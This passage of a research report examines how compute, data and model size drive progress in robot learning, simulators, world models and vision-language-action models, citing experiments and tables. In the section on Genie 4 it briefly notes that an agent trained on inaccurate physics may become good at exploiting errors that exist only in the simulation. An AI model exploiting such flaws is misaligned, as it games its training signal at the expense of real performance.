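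Domain randomisation lengthens training. Seo and colleagues note that it makes exploration harder and experience less informative, which had pushed humanoid training back from minutes to hours. The benefit also varies. In simulated tests of the space robot that combined thruster variation with outside disturbances, Schwartz and colleagues found that randomised training raised one algorithm's success rate from 88.0% to 96.6%, while PPO succeeded every time with or without it.

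Short training runs are useful because closing the gap between simulation and reality takes several attempts. Developers train a controller, test it on the robot, correct the simulator's errors and train again. With 15-minute runs, testing on the robot probably becomes the slowest step.

### Scaling up humanoid movement

Most humanoid controllers are small networks that learn one skill on a few chips. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a project at NVIDIA, tested whether humanoid control improves with scale as language models do. The task was motion tracking, in which a simulated robot receives a recorded human movement frame by frame and earns a reward for matching it. The same reward works for walking, dancing or crawling, so researchers don't have to design a new one for each movement they add.

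The recordings came from about 700 hours of motion capture. Luo and colleagues removed movements the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs, which left 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames. The largest run used 128 chips for seven days, about 21,000 chip-hours.

Tracking success rose with the amount of training data, the size of the network and the compute used. The main test had 7,016 clips of 182 kinds of movement that were absent from training. A network with 1.2 million parameters tracked 98.0% of the clips and one with 42 million tracked 99.6%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of five. The average error in the position of body parts fell from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres. Scale helped more with new kinds of movement than with new recordings of familiar kinds.

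In their compute experiment, Luo and colleagues used 16, 32 or 128 chips but gave every run the same 50,000 updates, so the extra chips supplied more experience per update. Performance had usually levelled off by the end of a run, at a higher level with more chips, so more time on the small cluster would probably not have made up for its lower throughput.

The new movements belonged to broad categories, such as locomotion and dance, that were well represented in training. The test was also fairly lenient, since an attempt failed only if the height of the robot's pelvis or extremities was off by more than 25 centimetres. A harder test used 68,326 movements from a public collection, many of them reconstructed from video, in a different simulator from the one used for training. SONIC tracked 97.2% of them. The best competing system tracked 78.5%, but the competing systems were trained on other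 datasets, so SONIC's lead could come from better methods, more data or both.

There is also some evidence that broad practice helps with a narrow skill. In simulated tests at up to 5 metres per second, SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of runs, compared with 43.0% for OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for walking at a commanded speed. Most of OpenHomie's failures were above 2 metres per second, and giving it more than eight chips did not improve it. SONIC's advantage looks like transfer from other movements, although its recordings included plenty of locomotion.

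SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements on the physical G1, with one attempt at each, and all 124 in simulation. The average error rose only from 22.3 millimetres in simulation to 25.7 on the robot. It hardly changed for the upper body, but for the feet it rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres, the largest increase. The feet make contact with the ground, and contact is also the hardest thing to simulate.

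SONIC follows movements but does not choose them, so Luo and colleagues connected it to a vision-language-action model, a robot controller built on a model pre-trained on images and text. This controller had learned five tasks from human demonstrations. Success averaged 75% across the tasks, with 10 to 20 attempts at each. In the most complex task, the robot had to pick up a soda can, carry it to a bin, open the lid with a foot pedal and throw the can in, and it succeeded in six of ten attempts. SONIC's body control had reached 99% in tracking tests, but this was evidently not enough to make the robot reliable at the whole task.

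### Where more copies stop helping

Adding copies raises total speed only until some part of the chip is fully occupied. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for surgical robots, which have to handle soft tissue and fluids, and reports its speed on one consumer graphics card. The simplest task, in which a cart balances a pole, reached 2.03 million steps per second with 8,192 copies. Another task, in which a rigid tool pushes a soft object, reached only 8,860 steps per second and stopped getting faster at around 512 copies.

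The simulator represents a soft object as many linked particles. At every step it has to find which particles touch and repeatedly correct their positions. With 512 copies running, each gets about 17 steps per second. If a step covered a twentieth of a second, as in the space benchmark, each copy would run slightly slower than real time, and the 512 together would produce 18 days of experience per hour instead of 62 years.

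Ou and colleagues found that the bottleneck could also be rendering camera images, simulating sensors, or memory use, which grows in proportion to the number of copies. In the computationally heavy tasks, training took only slightly longer than simulation alone, so a faster learning algorithm would have saved little time per step. An algorithm that needs fewer steps would still help.

Fast simulators can also be wrong. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with a physical experiment. A steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes, and the researchers recorded where the cubes lay five seconds later. They repeated the experiment 16 times and ran 16 copies of it in each simulator, using friction, weight and bounciness measured in a laboratory. The distance from reality in the table is the average distance between simulated and real cubes,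 using the one-to-one pairing that makes this average smallest. The speeds come from separate tests with a robot arm and with falling cubes, on one graphics card.

| Simulator | Arm: thousand steps/s | Falling cubes: thousand steps/s | Distance from reality (cm) | Difference between copies (cm) | Difference between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 149 | 74 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135 | 0.03 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
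| MJX | 1,905 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541 | 166 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Genesis | 11,124 | 22 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851 | 472 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Madrona | not supported | 481 | 212 | 33 | 11 |

Genesis, the fastest simulator for the arm, ran about 500 times slower with falling cubes, which constantly collide, while Isaac Lab slowed only fourfold. A simulator's speed on one task is therefore a poor guide to its speed on another.

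Six of the seven simulators placed the 2-centimetre-wide cubes within about 2.5 to 5.5 centimetres of the real ones. In the seventh, Madrona, the cubes met too little friction and slid far away. Some of the smaller distances may be due to chance, since two sets of real trials would not match perfectly either. Simulators whose copies differ from one another may also score better on this measure, because real collisions vary too.

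The copies differ, even though they all started in exactly the same state, because of rounding errors. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a graphics chip does not always use the same order. A tiny difference can decide which of two cubes touches first, and after a few collisions the results are centimetres apart. In three of the simulators, even repeating the entire experiment gave a different overall result. A researcher who compares two training methods with one run each could mistake this noise for an improvement.

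Zhang and colleagues recommend applying domain randomisation to a simulator that is already accurate, rather than using it to compensate for a consistent error. If every simulated copy has far too little friction, a small range of variation will not include the real value. Their physical test covers one kind of collision on one computer, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

### Worlds learned from data

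Engineers have to write a simulator's physics and build every object in it. A learned world model avoids this work because it is a network trained on recordings to predict what an agent will see next, given what it has seen and what it does. An agent can then practise inside the predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as planning during training, since the agent learns from many imagined attempts and can later act quickly without imagining any.

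*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) found that the prediction error of world models falls with scale much as it does for language models. The main data were 8.6 years of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge*. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.49 when the system divided each image into 256 tokens, and as C^0.62 when it used 540. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 3.1 times as large at 256 tokens per image and 4.2 times as large at 540. The 540-token estimate is uncertain, since another fitting method gave an exponent of 0.78.

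These laws describe how well a model predicts, not how well an agent acts. Pearce and colleagues point to earlier experiments in simple games, where networks that imitated skilled players scored higher when their loss was lower, with correlations stronger than −0.94. That supports using loss as a stand-in for performance in imitation learning. For world models, they compared loss with the quality of generated video and found correlations of around 0.8. Neither result shows how much a better world model improves an agent trained inside it. They also note, citing earlier research, that rewards in general do not follow power laws.

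*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improved through reinforcement learning on play that it simulated itself.

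The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which had far more pre-training but only imitated human players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice better isolates the effect of that practice. The practice made the agent faster and raised its success rate at every milestone compared, with larger gains at the harder ones.

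The world model also generalised to some extent. Hafner and colleagues gave it video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but recordings of the players' actions from only the ordinary one. In the other two, which look very different, it still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that complete action recordings would have given. However, it needed video of those dimensions, as a model trained only on the ordinary one made poor predictions in one of the others. Being able to learn from video that mostly lacks action recordings could be valuable for robotics, because ordinary video is plentiful and recordings of robot actions are scarce.

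Learned worlds take much more computation than hand-coded ones. Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames per second on an H100 chip, and the game runs at 20, so one simulated world runs only slightly faster than real time. Running many worlds at once would raise the total, but not by much. Each frame takes four passes over 256 tokens through a network of 1.6 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP per frame, or 6.6 × 10¹³ per simulated second. Even at its peak speed, the chip could produce only about 15 seconds of experience per second. The space simulator produced 547,000 seconds of experience per second on an older chip, although its world contained far less.

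The predictions also go wrong over time. Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change or become unclear. A person playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks. In the best earlier model, a person could complete five, and large structures tended to appear after the player had placed only a few blocks.

Newer models cover far more kinds of worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates an interactive scene from a written description at 24 frames per second. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that its successor, released as a research preview in October 2026, lasts up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. The two accounts of Genie 3's duration conflict, perhaps because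 they use different standards of consistency.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adapted Genie 3 to generate simulated camera images and laser distance measurements. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, this lets it simulate events its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo published no measurements of how accurate these scenes are or how much they improve its driving.

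World models can also help an agent while it works. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a single model to propose actions, predict what it would see after each one and revise its plan before acting. In four environments, this ability carried over to settings outside the training data, and training the model to compare imagined futures improved it further. Planning this way uses more inference compute for each decision, much as written reasoning does in a language model.

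Errors matter more when an agent trains in a generated world than when a person explores one for fun. According to news.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind says that objects in Genie 4 can change during long sessions or after several edits, and that complex physics and spatial accuracy remain unsolved. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that do not exist outside the simulation. More computation can make this worse, since longer practice gives the agent more chances to find and exploit the same error.

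## Experiments on robots: transfer to new objects, places and tasks

Simulators are least reliable when objects touch, and robots that fold, pack or assemble things touch them most of the time. These robots therefore learn largely from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to imitate the recording. Because demonstrations are slow to collect, researchers start from models pre-trained on images and text, hoping to need fewer demonstrations. If this works, the compute used for ordinary pre-training also improves robots' physical skills.

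More robot data and better hardware also raise success rates, and many published experiments change all these factors at once. The most informative experiments vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model has two parts. The backbone is the pre-trained model, which processes the camera images and a written instruction. The action head is a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal values into commands for the robot's arms and hands.

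*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows a common design. An image encoder converts the camera pictures into tokens, and the backbone processes them together with the instruction's tokens, without generating any text. The action head takes the backbone's internal values (5,120 numbers per token in the largest version) and the robot's current state, and produces a "chunk" of successive commands. In one set of tests, each chunk had 16 commands, and the robot carried out eight before taking new pictures and repeating the process.

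The head produces each chunk by a method called flow matching. During training, it receives a mixture of a demonstrated chunk A and random numbers ε:

A_τ = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The head learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, it starts from fresh random numbers and takes four steps in the direction it predicts. Suppose one number in the chunk should be 8 and the random start is 2. Then A − ε is 6, so four quarter-steps give 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8.

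Starting from noise lets a network produce several valid movements for the same scene. If half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average movement will drive the arm into the cup.

Recordings of robot movements are scarce, and faster chips don't reduce the human time needed to make them. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) says that developers cannot scrape these recordings from the web, and that even very large collections cover only a small sample of possible scenes, objects, robots and kinds of contact. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, note that the human time required grows in proportion to the amount of data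 collected.

### A larger backbone

Yu and colleagues compared six backbones with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They froze each backbone and trained a new action head on top of it, using the same head design, demonstrations and number of training steps on each benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO-PRO tests the same controllers, without retraining, after the surroundings or objects are changed. RoboCasa tests simulated kitchens that differ from those in training.

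| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 30 demonstrations | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 91.2 | 29.3 | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 90.7 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 42.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8B | 93.7 | 31.3 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 93.6 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32B | 94.0 | 30.1 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552B | 96.1 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 54.9 |

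The backbones perform similarly on familiar tasks but differ more when the scene changes. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, which depend on following the instruction, a change of surroundings cut the largest model's success rate from 96.8% to 47.8% and the 32B Qwen model's from 93.2% to 11.6%. So the largest backbone transfers best, but it still fails about half the time in the new surroundings.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations per task. The table shows success on the Goal tasks and on the Long tasks, which chain several steps together. The two smaller backbones are from the Cosmos family.

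| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2B | Goal, 32B | Goal, 552B | Long, 2B | Long, 32B | Long, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4 | 61.2 | 77.4 | 24.0 | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| 50 | 85.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 86.8 |

On the Goal tasks, the largest backbone did about as well with 10 demonstrations as the 2B backbone did with 50. It scored 2.2 points higher, but that difference is within the noise of 500 test runs. On the Long tasks, the largest backbone matched the 2B backbone's 50-demonstration result with 25 demonstrations, but not with 10. With 50 demonstrations, the 32B backbone did as well as the largest on the Goal tasks.

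Part of this advantage is faster learning. Every controller in the table trained for 5,000 steps. When Yu and colleagues trained the 2B version on five demonstrations for 40,000 steps, its success on the Goal tasks rose from 39.4% to 69.6%. The largest version stayed at about 77% however long it trained, so the gap shrank from 38 points to about 8. On the Long tasks, a gap of about 17 points remained, even though the largest version trained for only half as many steps. More computation on the action head can therefore replace part of the benefit of a large backbone.

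In the physical test, a robot had to pick up a phone charger with one arm, pass it to the other, line up the plug with the socket and push it in. With the charger near its usual position, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials using the 2B backbone and 9 of 10 using the 552B backbone. When the researchers moved or turned the charger, or moved the power strip, it succeeded in 5 of 15 trials with the smaller backbone and 8 of 15 with the larger. These samples are small enough that two equally good controllers would differ by five or more successes in ten trials roughly one time in 20.

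All the failures near the usual position happened during insertion, which requires the most precision. The two controllers had almost identical errors when predicting the commands in held-out recordings (0.0095 and 0.0094), so it was impossible to tell from these errors which controller could insert the plug. This prediction error is the robot counterpart of a language model's loss.

The larger backbone took longer to produce each chunk (384 milliseconds versus 311) but finished its successful attempts sooner (a median of 114 seconds versus 147) because it spent less time on the insertion. In the kitchen tests, it needed four Nvidia H200 chips, while each smaller backbone needed one.

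### Size or training

Because the demonstrations, the action head and the robot stayed the same, the gains in *ScaleVLA* must come from the backbone or from how the action head uses its output. The backbone's size isn't necessarily the cause, because the largest backbone also belongs to a different model family and has a mixture-of-experts design. In the kitchen tests, it passed 568 tokens per observation to the action head, while the others passed 212. Each controller was also trained only once.

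Among the smaller models, success in the changed scenes did not rise consistently with size. From 2B to 32B parameters, it fell from 29.3% to 22.8% in the Qwen family and rose from 23.3% to 30.1% in the Cosmos family. If size were the main cause of the improvement, the improvement should have begun within these families. Size may start to matter only above 32B, but DeepSeek's training could equally be responsible. A cleaner experiment would compare several sizes of one family, up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

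*Beyond Data Scaling* raised success rates by 7.6 to 21.4 points through extra training, without changing the model's size. The researchers continued training existing backbones on recordings from many kinds of robot before any work on the final task. They froze the lower layers and mixed in ordinary picture captions to protect what the model had learned from images and text, and they trained three action heads at once so that the backbone would not specialise in one. The whole project used 16 chips. On a humanoid absent from the extra training, the model reached 49.5% with a fifth of the available recordings, while GR00T-N1.6, an earlier robot model, reached 47.6% with all of them.

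The results of Yu and colleagues' charger test are consistent with this. They also tried the backbone of π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, which is much smaller than DeepSeek's model but has trained on a large amount of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and in 7 of 15 with the charger or power strip moved. Training on robot data had given the small backbone most of the ability that the large one gained from images and text.

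### More data or more varied data

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separately tested the effects of recording more demonstrations and of recording them with more objects and in more places. A controller's performance with new objects and in new places improved as a power law in the number of training objects and places. When these numbers stayed fixed, extra demonstrations produced no clear power law.

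According to Sartor and Thompson, the exponents in that study lay between 0.446 and 0.844. Ten times as many objects or places would therefore remove between 64% and 86% of the shortfall from a perfect score, a much larger improvement than pre-training gets from ten times the compute. For the Mouse Arrangement task, Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 in new surroundings would take 1,191 combinations of place and object. The true number could be higher, because they had only six data points, too few to estimate a floor for the shortfall, and so assumed it could fall to zero.

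Sartor and Thompson looked for such laws across the field. They screened 327 papers on robot models, of which 13% contained some kind of scaling experiment, and fitted a separate curve to every experiment with at least three data points:

error rate = (A/X)^α + E

X is the amount of data, the number of parameters or the compute, and E is the error floor. The last column of the table shows the increase in X needed to halve the error above that floor.

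| What increased | Experiments | Median α | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data | 131 | 0.217 | 24× |
| Model size | 34 | 0.172 | 56× |
| Compute | 24 | 0.105 | 736× |

The figure for compute is the least reliable, since all 24 experiments come from one paper and the largest used only about 10¹⁹ FLOP. A close fit also proves little, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through many sets of three points. The averages leave out the 13% of experiments whose exponents were outside the range 0 to 1, including any in which more resources made the robot worse.

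Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language modelling does. But they compare their exponents with ones that Kaplan and colleagues fitted without allowing for a minimum achievable loss, which can understate an exponent considerably. A failure rate and a prediction error are also different quantities, so developers can't use the comparison to decide where to use compute.

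They found a mean data exponent of 0.389 for tasks like those in training and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. Ten times as much data thus removed about 59% of the error above the floor on familiar tasks but only 30% on unfamiliar ones. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, and they contain just 15 and 27 experiments. Still, the direction of the difference fits Lin and colleagues' finding that more data without more variety does little to improve performance in new places.

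### GEN-0 and GEN-1

The largest experiments with physical data come from the robotics company Generalist, which is the only source for its results. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes pre-training on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces, with another 10,000 hours added each week. To avoid the limit of steering robots remotely, the company gives people wearable recording devices, so the pre-training data contain only human movements.

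Generalist found that the error in predicting the next action fell as a power law in the amount of pre-training data. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving, which the company calls a phase transition. It also reports that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the volume. Prediction error is a doubtful measure by itself, as the charger test showed, but Generalist also compared models on physical robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. Models with more pre-training data succeeded more often in these comparisons too.

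Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, gives success rates for three tasks, each learned from about an hour of robot data for GEN-1.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The improvement from the first column to the second is good evidence that pre-training on human movements helps, because the version without it is otherwise the same as GEN-0. The improvement from the second column to the third has several causes. Generalist expanded the dataset to over half a million hours and used more compute, but it also changed the pre-training method, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, doubling the data would cut the average failure rate from 36% to about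 31%, but it fell to 1%. Unless Generalist's data are far more effective than usual, most of the improvement came from something other than the extra data. The company says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99% success.

By August 2026 the emphasis had moved to learning new tasks quickly. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a model with 30 seconds of memory could attempt a task after one recorded demonstration, without further training. Its average success rate across ten tasks was 59%. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or a zip.

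In one example, the model trained briefly on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. As far as Generalist could tell, nothing in the training data showed a dustpan used that way. The company selected this example, but it shows a strong form of transfer because the dustpan required a different movement, not just an adjusted sweep.

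### The cost of precision

Variety helps a robot in new places, but industrial assembly usually happens in a fixed place and requires parts to fit within a few millimetres. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations a robot needs as a task's tolerance gets tighter in *The Curse of Precision*. They did more than 100 training runs in simulation on three tasks. In one, a robot arm pushes a square peg into a square hole, and the precision P is the clearance between them, which ranged from 10 millimetres down to 4.

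Their law gives the number of demonstrations N needed for a chosen success rate:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the success rate. The constant c is the limit of the whole system, and N grows without bound as P approaches it. For the peg at 70% success, c is 2.35 millimetres, m is 14.95 and n is 7.55. (The fitted constants agree with one another only if the logarithm is to base 2.) At a clearance of 5 millimetres,

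log₂ N = 14.95/(5 − 2.35) + 7.55 ≈ 13.2

which gives about 9,400 demonstrations.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 70% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 730 |
| 7 mm | 1,700 |
| 5 mm | 9,400 |
| 4 mm | 100,000 |
| 3 mm (outside the tested range) | 1.6 billion |

The training sets that Xu and colleagues mention have between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations, so the lower rows are extrapolations. The exact form of the law is less certain than the trend, because it comes from five clearances with one training run per point. The trend is visible in the direct measurements. At 10 millimetres, failures fell as N^(−0.72), so ten times the data removed 81% of them. At 4 millimetres, the exponent was 0.19, and the same increase removed 35%. Two laboratories running the same experiment could therefore report very different scaling laws because one used a tighter hole.

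Near the limit, changing the system works better than collecting more data. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. If m and n stayed the same, the 5-millimetre peg would take about 1.5 million demonstrations instead of 9,400.

Training on clearer demonstrations lowered the limit, c, to 1.27 millimetres. In the original recordings, a scripted expert made two small corrections at the edge of the hole before pushing the peg in. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres, but the recordings were hard to imitate because similar images led to different movements. For the clearer demonstrations, Xu and colleagues used a second expert that pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time, and they kept only the successful attempts.

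The network also had to be large enough. In a third task, rolling a ball to a distant target, a small network did not improve consistently with more data, while a larger one followed the power law closely. Extra compute helps here because it makes it possible to use a network large enough to learn from the data.

These experiments used only imitation, with a conventional network trained from scratch for each task. A strong pre-trained backbone might lower c or flatten the curve. The charger results suggest that it could, because the largest backbone gained most at the insertion stage with the same demonstrations and cameras. Reinforcement learning might also help, because the robot could practise the last few millimetres without a demonstrator.

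It is also hard to know in advance which sensors a task needs. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had thought that inserting a key would require force sensing, but then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did it with only cameras after training on more demonstrations. More data can apparently compensate for a missing sensor when the system is still some way from its performance limit.

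### Language models as controllers

General language models can now control robots without an action head, by writing programs or naming positions for the gripper. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model had five practice runs per task and could save notes for itself, then attempted ten household and industrial tasks with altered rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot balanced.

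OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0, including partial credit. All nine models earned full marks for steering through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. They did badly at picking things up. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt at lifting a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms.

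Scores rose quickly from one model version to the next. GPT-6 Astra had scored 46.1, 25 points below its successor, and Claude Fable gained 28 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Every model used the same hardware and balance controller, so these gains came from the language models. The scores don't show whether the models improved through larger training runs, better methods or practice on similar tasks.

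The software that connects the model to the robot matters just as much. In a test by the group Robocurve, GPT-6 Astra had to use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. New software let it adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands without waiting for another response. The model then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average processing cost fell from $164 to $13.

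Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly reports that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. A language model's broad knowledge therefore seems to transfer well to deciding what to do, but less well to controlling movement.

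Results on RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, show a similar pattern. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models did well on the precise tasks. Astra briefly had the highest average, but a few more precision tasks could have put another model first. Because rankings depend on the choice of tasks, one can also conclude less from NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, where the best language-model agent succeeds in 86% of its trials and the best vision-language-action model in 49%.

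Speed is another obstacle. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra pauses for seconds at a time before moving, which is too slow for most robot tasks and for reacting to sudden changes in its surroundings. *ScaleVLA* avoids such delays by using a large model's internal values and skipping the written reasoning. Faster hardware would shorten Astra's pauses only if it raised serial speed.

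Epoch AI expects general models to do a growing share of robots' cognitive work, such as deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a plan. Specialised models can then handle the movement.

### A factory trial

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a system that divides the work between a reasoning model, which makes plans, and a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. In a pilot announced in November 2026, the system controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). DeepMind reports a success rate of 96%.

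Apptronik's chief executive said that the models improved markedly with a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory. This is stronger evidence of practical use than a laboratory score, but weak evidence of transfer, because the robot had trained for this kind of task before it arrived.

In DeepMind's laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task. These are relative increases, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. Some of the earlier rates were low. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version, using five-fingered hands, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but 36% of the time at screwing one in. With simple two-fingered grippers, the same version reached 74% on general picking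 and placing. These figures suggest that more complex hands had not yet made the robot more reliable, though they don't show that grippers are better, because the tasks differ.

The new version's gains have more than one cause. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from recordings of real scenes, which the developers combined with real demonstrations. They also used 5,000 hours of touch data shared between different robots. Argon's simulations use computation to produce robot data, so even with a complete account of the training, it would be hard to attribute that part of the gain to either computation or data.

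At a 96% success rate, one attempt in 25 fails. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

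## Comparisons of released models: how much of the gain is due to compute

Most researchers cannot afford controlled experiments at the size of commercial models, but they can compare released models, which span a huge range of training compute. These models also differ in training text, design, developer and release date, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate.

### A regression on 809 models

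Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute C as 6ND and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. Then they fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

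Here y is the score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The period term, which divides release dates into three periods, captures improvements that all developers shared. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage at a given amount of compute, and the remainder is specific to each model.

Ten times the compute adds 1 to log₁₀ C and therefore 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds y/(1 − y) by 2.2. A score of 50% has odds of 1, which become 2.2, so the score rises to 2.2/3.2, or 69%. The last column of the table instead uses 0.47, the coefficient for the larger half of the models from major developers.

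| Score before | 10× compute | 100× compute | 10× compute, large models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 83% | 61% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 93% |

The 0.79 coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so ten times the compute could plausibly raise a score of 50% to between 60% and 76%. The lower coefficient for large models may be due to diminishing returns or to errors in the compute estimates. Such errors tend to flatten a fitted slope and are largest for the biggest commercial models.

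Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds. Release period and developer together explained 21%, leaving 47% unexplained.

The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Their results therefore describe the generation before today's leading models.

### At the frontier and below it

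Compute mattered much more for the best models than for the rest. The highest-scoring model was Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%) in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%) in the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute. These shares depend on where the scale starts, so the change from one model to the next, which the table breaks down, is easier to interpret. The table's second comparison is between the first model from a major developer to reach 15% and the smallest one to do so later.

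| Change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
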